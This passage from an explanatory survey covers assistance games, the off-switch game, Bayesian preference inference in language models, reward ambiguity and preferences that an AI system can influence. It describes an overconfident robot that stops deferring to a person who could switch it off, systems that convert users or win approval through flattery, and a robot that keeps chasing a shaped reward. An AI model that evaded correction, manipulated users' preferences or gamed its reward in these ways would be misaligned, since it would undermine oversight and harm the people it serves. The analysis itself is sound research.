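| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
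| Imitation of recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model approximates Boltzmann rationality and predicts people worst. Part of its error may come from overconfidence, because a model that builds almost perfectly gives tiny probabilities to ordinary human mistakes. A lower β would reduce that overconfidence. But people also look around, wander and build in an order that no score for the finished house would predict. The two reward-maximising models also produced the worst assistants. Pure imitation predicted single actions best but built too slowly, as its small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combined imitation with planning.

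With this simulated builder, AssistanceZero cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or remove from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper cut the number only to 241. The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because the recordings contained only about nine sessions with a human helper, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation as much as it needed.

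Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it used corrections. When someone removed one block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero removed the other excess blocks.

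Laidlaw and colleagues didn't include an RLHF assistant, so the study doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. Such an assistant would have been hard to build, since people can't easily judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. They suggest treating a chat as an assistance game in which the assistant doesn't know the user's task and the reward comes at the end of the conversation, so that asking a clarifying question could lead to a higher reward. But most requests to a chatbot don't come with anything like a house plan, which a computer can check block by block.

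### When a machine should let a person decide

An assistant that is uncertain about the reward has a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) reduces this to a simple game in which a robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +2 to the person with probability $p$ and −2 otherwise. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows which case applies but makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. The expected values are

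$$
\text{act: } 2p - 2(1-p) = 4p-2, \qquad \text{defer: } 0.95 \times 2p - 0.05 \times 2(1-p) = 2p - 0.1
$$

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −1.88 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.88 | 0 |

At 0.6, deferring is worth far more because the person blocks nearly all the bad actions. At 0.99, bad actions are so rare that the person's mistakes do more harm than their oversight prevents. In general, if the person errs with probability $e$, deferring beats acting when $p$ is below $1-e$, and beats switching off when $p$ is above $e$. A person who never errs is always worth consulting, provided that consulting them has no drawbacks. The robot gains nothing from deferring to someone who decides by tossing a coin. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also notes that a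 robot has less incentive to defer when it is very certain about what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

A fixed error rate is probably too simple. If the person follows the Boltzmann model, a 5% error rate when 2 points are at stake means that β is about 1.5. With only 0.2 points at stake, the same person would err 43% of the time, and the robot would do better to act alone whenever $p$ exceeded 0.57. Under this model, people are therefore most worth consulting when the most points are at stake.

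The robot's calculation also depends on its own estimate of $p$, so overconfidence can make it act when it should defer, just as it can make a controller act when it should ask. If the true reward function is missing from the robot's list and the action is always bad, acting reduces the reward by 2 each time and deferring reduces it by 0.1. The robot therefore stops deferring when its false certainty makes deference most valuable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also treats the robot's belief about the action's value as subjective, so the game does not guarantee that the belief is accurate.

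### How language models update beliefs about a user

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models learn about a user from the user's choices. A simulated user looked for flights over five rounds. In each round, the language model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then found out which one the user preferred. There were 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough to calculate the exact Bayesian belief. The researchers then measured how often each assistant chose correctly from new sets of flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time:

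| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian calculation | 58% | 81% |

Most of the original models learned little after the first round, and asking them to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current models. Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, although many of the guesses were wrong. The guesses show what to conclude from the available evidence, whereas a correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the user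 has not yet revealed. Training on the guesses also helped with new tasks, raising Gemma's accuracy on hotel recommendations from 37% to 66%.

Qiu and colleagues then used choices from 500 real people. The Bayesian assistant did much worse than before, and the language models trained to imitate it outperformed it. Participants often chose flights that contradicted their stated preferences, and the assistant handled these choices badly because its input model checks only whether a set of preferences is compatible with each choice. This amounts to an infinite β, so one careless choice can eliminate the right answer. A finite β would probably have narrowed the gap. The untrained language models also did well with real people, because many people want cheap flights, which a good prior is enough to predict. However, they still didn't improve from one round to the next.

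### Beliefs that a model holds but doesn't use

A language model can infer something about a user and then fail to use it. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It measured how far each model's probabilities were from the exact Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between the smallest Llama model and the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the user's rating of a new film. The models saw only each type's average ratings, so they had less information than the Bayesian calculation used. This explains why there is a gap, but not why predictions got worse as inference about the user got better.

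The same study included simulated patients who exaggerated or played down their symptoms. "Worst pain ever" might come from an anxious patient with a minor complaint or from a careful one in real danger, so the model needs something like a separate input model for each patient. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true style. Several judged urgency better when the prompt included the style they had inferred, so they evidently hadn't been making full use of it. In another test, about social conflicts, models favoured the user more when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the facts, perhaps partly because their own reassuring replies stayed in the conversation and influenced later judgements, much as a controller can mistake its own motion for the operator's.

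*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the models from the flight experiment. The version of Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers used probes, simple statistical models that read information from a network's internal activity, to estimate each version's belief about the user. Both versions contained such a belief, mostly in the middle layers, but it was more accurate after Bayesian training.

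To find out whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers altered the internal activity to resemble that for a user with a particular preference, then checked whether the recommendation changed or stayed the same as it should. The version with Bayesian training passed 77% of the time, while the version trained on correct answers passed 52% of the time, close to chance. When the researchers instead put the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight, agreement rose by only 2 percentage points for the first version but by 9 for the second. The model trained on correct answers had information about the user that it didn't fully use.

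This is fairly good evidence that the Bayesian training produced something like a working belief. It isn't conclusive, because the alteration worked only when it covered several layers and more than thirty positions in the text. The accuracy of the decoded belief also didn't predict how close the model's choice came to the Bayesian one in a given conversation.

Newer models also learn from longer conversations. In the preference tasks in *BASIS* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5's score for inferring what a user believes rose from 46 in the basic setting to 62 with five steps of interaction and 64 with ten. In education tasks it rose from 45 to 54 and then 64. Most of the improvement across the study came in the first few turns. An ideal learner would often level off too, so researchers need an exact calculation to compare with, as in the flight task, to tell whether a plateau is a failure.

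*Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model only to supply a prior for a new user's preferences, then updates it with Bayes' rule as the user makes choices. This was never significantly worse than giving the choices to the language model directly, and on some datasets it was better by up to 17 percentage points. The language model's prior helped most at the start. On three datasets, a learner without this prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice. Models that took their prior from other people's choices did better still, which supports starting each new joystick operator at the group's average when recordings of other operators exist.

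## What behaviour cannot reveal about a person's preferences

Different preferences can produce the same inputs. If each input is as likely under one explanation of the operator's behaviour as under another, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both explanations by the same number, so their ratio stays at its prior value however long the operator steers.

### Strength, direction and detours

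The Boltzmann model depends only on the product of β and the value of an input, so a controller can't tell from choices alone how strongly someone wants something. Suppose one operator has β = 2 and values a step towards the cup at 1, while another has β = 1 and values the same step at 2. Their inputs are indistinguishable, though the first operator may be steady-handed and mildly interested in the cup, and the second shaky and very thirsty. The controller can still help either of them, because doubling every value doesn't change which object is best. The difference would matter if both people wanted the arm at once and the controller had to serve the one who cared more.

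Behaviour does reveal the size of a reward if the observer already knows β. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, held β fixed in a simulated grid world and quadrupled all the rewards, which brought the simulated person's choices closer to perfect. But the observer has to learn β from something other than those choices.

A negative β describes a person who favours the inputs that serve their goal worst. That sounds absurd, but someone who holds the joystick back to front behaves this way. Suppose the cup is at 0° and a spoon lies directly behind the hand, at 180°. A push at angle $\theta$ is worth $\cos\theta$ to someone who wants the cup and $-\cos\theta$ to someone who wants the spoon. Since

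$$
2 \times \cos\theta = (-2) \times (-\cos\theta)
$$

an operator who seeks the cup with β = 2 and one who seeks the spoon with β = −2 give every push with the same probability. If the controller starts with the two objects equally likely and a 1% chance that β is −2, repeated pushes at 0° raise the odds for the cup to 99 to 1, and no number of further pushes will raise them any higher. The Boltzmann controllers described so far avoid this problem by assuming that β is never negative.

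A further ambiguity arises when rewards can attach to places along the way. Take any reward function, add 3 points for the push that moves the hand over a table mat, and subtract 3 for the push that takes it off again. Every trip across the mat has the same total as before, so the operator has no reason to steer differently. This is called potential shaping:

$$
R'(x,u,x') = R(x,u,x') + \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)
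$$

Here $\Phi$ gives each state a number (3 over the mat and 0 elsewhere), and $\gamma$, the discount on later rewards, is 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that even an observer who knows how the machine moves and how the person discounts can recover the reward function only up to a term of this kind.

The extra term does no harm until something changes. If a robot has learned the version with the mat, which gives 3 points for the push itself, and somebody then puts a box on the mat, the push will no longer move the hand but will still earn 3 points. The robot may then keep pushing against the box indefinitely.

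Behaviour can also fail to reveal a person's beliefs. An operator who pushes steadily at 45° may want the bottle, or may want the cup and misjudge the arm's directions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world. It studies which actions an AI might take in new situations, given the world models that fit its past behaviour.

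### Why simple explanations do not settle the matter

Someone who reaches for a cup might want it, or might hate cups and always do the opposite of what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that the second explanation is no more complicated than the first, although its apparent complexity is the obvious reason nobody seriously considers it.

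They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every state still has to divide that behaviour between the two parts. Any reward function is possible, because there is always some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. For an operator who always steers to the cup, all of these work:

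| What the operator wants | How the operator plans |
|---|---|
| To grasp the cup | Chooses the inputs that serve the goal best |
| Nothing at all | Steers to the cup whatever the rewards are |
| To make each of these pushes for its own sake | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid making each of these pushes | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
| To stay away from the cup | Chooses the inputs that serve the goal worst |

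Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can generate the behaviour from any explanation by applying its planner to its reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The three middle rows of the table need only that program and a few extra lines, such as an instruction to give 1 point for whatever the program does, so they are among the simplest explanations. The last row differs from the first by two minus signs, one on the reward function and one in the planner, so it is about as simple as the first.

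The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. The proofs assume a language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, which seems reasonable for ordinary languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation of a real person is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their reasons is that such an explanation has to specify how strong each bias is. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is less convincing for an operator who steers well, because a short program for reaching the cup efficiently may describe everything they do. The sensible explanation could then be about as simple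 as the degenerate ones, though it still couldn't be much simpler than they are. The argument about minus signs does not depend on the conjecture.

Without any assumption about the planner, the possible harm is large. Whatever a machine does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the maximum possible loss. This is a worst-case result and does not show how likely such a reward function is.

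### What assumptions and further evidence add

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One such assumption is that β is positive, which is enough to decide between the cup and the spoon but too crude to separate most biases from preferences. Someone who always takes the long way round the table may dislike the short way or may never have noticed it.

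A second kind of feedback can make an odd explanation less likely. Suppose the operator pushes at 0° and also says "the cup". Suppose too that people correctly name the object they want 19 times out of 20. An operator who wants the spoon must have made two mistakes, holding the joystick backwards and naming the wrong object. If those mistakes are independent, the odds for the cup rise from 99 to 1 to 1,881 to 1. But speech is also behaviour. The 19-in-20 figure is an assumption about how people's words relate to what they want, and a planner that reverses everything would also reverse the spoken answer.

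Designers can test some of these assumptions on tasks with known rewards. If they tell an operator to grasp the spoon and the operator pushes at 0°, the joystick is probably the wrong way round. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to learn how to infer rewards from behaviour, without first specifying a model of the person. This still assumes that people behave the same way with an assigned goal as with their own. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because a researcher has no independent access to a real person's reward function.

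Varying the situation removes some ambiguities completely. If the designer moves the spoon from 180° to 270°, an operator who wants the spoon but steers backwards will push at 90°, while one who wants the cup will still push at 0°. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward function carries over to new environments, even when the data do not fully determine it, if actions had sufficiently different effects in the training environments.

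However, rearranging the table cannot expose an operator who wants to stay away from the cup but always does the opposite of what they want, because this person steers towards the cup wherever it is. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore distinguish their problem, in which people's rationality is unknown, from the older ones. Observing perfectly rational people in enough environments can determine their rewards apart from scale and an added constant, but observing people of unknown rationality may not.

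### When the model of the person is wrong

Even under the usual assumptions, the model of the person will be wrong in some respects, in assistance games as elsewhere. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors leave the inferred reward function usable. They consider a learner that has unlimited data but assumes one model of the person while the person follows another. Their strict standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, while their lenient standard only requires the two to agree on which policies are best.

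| Assumed model | Errors that meet the strict standard | Errors that meet the lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None, and even the right model can fail | None |
| Boltzmann | A wrong positive β | Any behaviour that gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most likely |
| Maximum entropy | A wrong setting for the amount of randomness | Some, but with no simple description |

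A learner can correctly identify the direction an operator most prefers but still misjudge their preferences among the others. For example, one operator has a tremor that turns 30% of pushes 45° anticlockwise. When this operator wants the cup, 0° is still the most common push, so a learner that can give each direction its own value correctly identifies 0° as the best. But because the slips all go towards the bottle, the learner also wrongly infers that the operator would rather stray towards it than away from it.

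A wrong discount or a wrong model of how the machine moves is more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that these errors break even the lenient guarantee for all three standard models, and they expect the same of most natural alternatives. They note that designers usually choose the discount rather arbitrarily. However, the theorems require exact agreement, and a discount of 0.98 instead of 0.99 would presumably lead to similar policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate examine how much the size of an error matters.

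A good fit to the recordings doesn't show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that any behaviour that gives every action a nonzero probability has a maximum-entropy explanation under some reward function. The designer who compared recorded directions with the cosine model could detect the tremor only because that model was too rigid to fit it. A more flexible model would have fitted the tremor perfectly, as if it were a preference.

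### How much a small error matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. They first prove a theorem for continuous actions. For any recorded actions and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

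Suppose a joystick reports exact angles and the recording contains one push, at 3.17°. Suppose also that the person behaves as the controller's model predicts, except that when they want the plate they strongly favour angles between 3.1699° and 3.1701°. The model is still almost right overall because that range is so narrow. But the recorded push falls within it, so the controller infers that the person wanted the cup when they wanted the plate.

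Nobody steers like this, and Hong and colleagues' other main theorem excludes such cases. It assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Then

$$
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D
$$

where $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true reward parameters, $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed model from the person's actual behaviour, and $c$ is the minimum curvature. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The assumption is plausible for many biases, although Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

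The theorems also bound $D$ for a person with a mistaken idea of how the machine moves, but the bound can be very loose. With eight actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the person's expected transitions guarantees only that $D$ is below 1,600. By comparison, the divergence between wanting the cup and wanting the bottle in the joystick model is 0.41. The theorems therefore give reason to expect better models to give better inferences, but a designer can't use them to determine when a model is good enough.

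The experiments were more encouraging. Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander in which the position of the landing pad varied, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers then inferred the pad's position from this policy's behaviour, using models of the player that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The error in the inferred position fell as the model got closer to the imitation.

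The preference in this test was a single number, and the theorems assume that behaviour determines the reward uniquely. Hong and colleagues therefore set aside the ambiguities that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Better models are also hard to obtain. In 2019 work that Hong and colleagues cite, Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and found this difficult without prior knowledge.

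### When mistakes are informative

A controller can sometimes learn more from an operator who makes mistakes than from a perfectly rational one. Suppose an operator can carry a cup over a laptop, at a penalty of $w$ points, or around it, at a penalty of 2. If $w$ is above 2, a perfectly rational operator goes around every time, so the controller can't distinguish a $w$ of 4 from a $w$ of 6. An operator with β = 1 passes over the laptop on about 12 trips in 100 if $w$ is 4 and on about 2 if it is 6, so the controller can estimate $w$ from how often this happens.

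Chan and colleagues found that systematic biases can have the same effect. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight, behaviour at some strength of the bias revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did, if the observer knew the bias exactly.

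In one driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they valued speed. An observer with the correct model therefore learned almost nothing about the driver's preferences. Its log-loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing uniformly among the four possible reward functions. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, so their behaviour revealed more about their preferences, and the log-loss fell to 0.690.

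The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. An observer that assumed Boltzmann noise when the person had a systematic bias could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the observer wrongly infers that the nearby reward is almost as large. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

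These results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' seemingly more favourable ones, because a very short-sighted person behaves very differently from what the Boltzmann model predicts. Chan and colleagues also gave each simulated person only one bias. Real people have a mixture of biases, which is harder to identify.

### Preferences that change, or that the system changes

A switch probability lets a controller keep up when an operator changes goal from the cup to the plate, and within a task it makes sense to serve the new goal. Other changes of mind are harder. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. A switch model could detect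 the change at once and assign a probability of 0.99 that she now prefers fast food, but that probability doesn't determine whether the assistant should follow her current preference or her earlier one.

Carroll and colleagues represent a person's state of mind with a parameter $\theta$, which determines the person's reward function $R_\theta$. $\theta$ can change at every step, and the AI's actions can affect how it changes. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every $\theta$ that the person might reach.

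In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first theory scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new preferences. If the system adds up these scores, its total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so its best policy is to convert him. Most people would object to that. But the scores could be the same for a smoker who resents the first message about quitting and is glad of the later ones, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the influence is legitimate.

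The researchers compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts:

| Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| The person's view at the end | Ignores any objection they had before they changed |
| The person's view at the start | Can lock in preferences they might have outgrown |
| The views they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
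| The view at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit almost no action |
| The view at each moment, with no planning ahead | Still permits influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait |
| One chosen view | Somebody has to choose it |
| Act only if every possible view prefers it to inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

The researchers argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement resemble the first rule. RLHF for language models resembles the second, because people rate an answer after it has influenced them, so flattery can earn a high rating. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons rely on simplifications.

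All eight rules had full information about the person's possible reward functions and how they would change. Better inference therefore wouldn't remove the difficulty, although it could show more precisely when Alice changed her mind.

A switch model, like a controller's accuracy, can hide the system's influence on what operators want. Suppose the robot arm succeeds in 95% of attempts to grasp the bottle but only 60% of attempts to grasp the cup, and its steady pressure towards the bottle leads half of the operators who wanted the cup to switch. If designers score the controller by whether operators get what they want at the end, the pressure raises its score among everyone who initially wanted the cup from 0.60 to 0.775. A switch probability estimated from the recordings would show that people often switch from the cup to the bottle, but not why. Comparing assisted runs with unassisted ones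 would show how much influence the controller had, but designers would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on Carroll and colleagues' work and treats influence as unavoidable in any system that people use regularly. It proposes that designers govern this influence instead of trying to guarantee neutrality. Governing it still requires a judgement about which of a person's changing preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, because people generally manage to help one another without a theory of which past or future self to serve.
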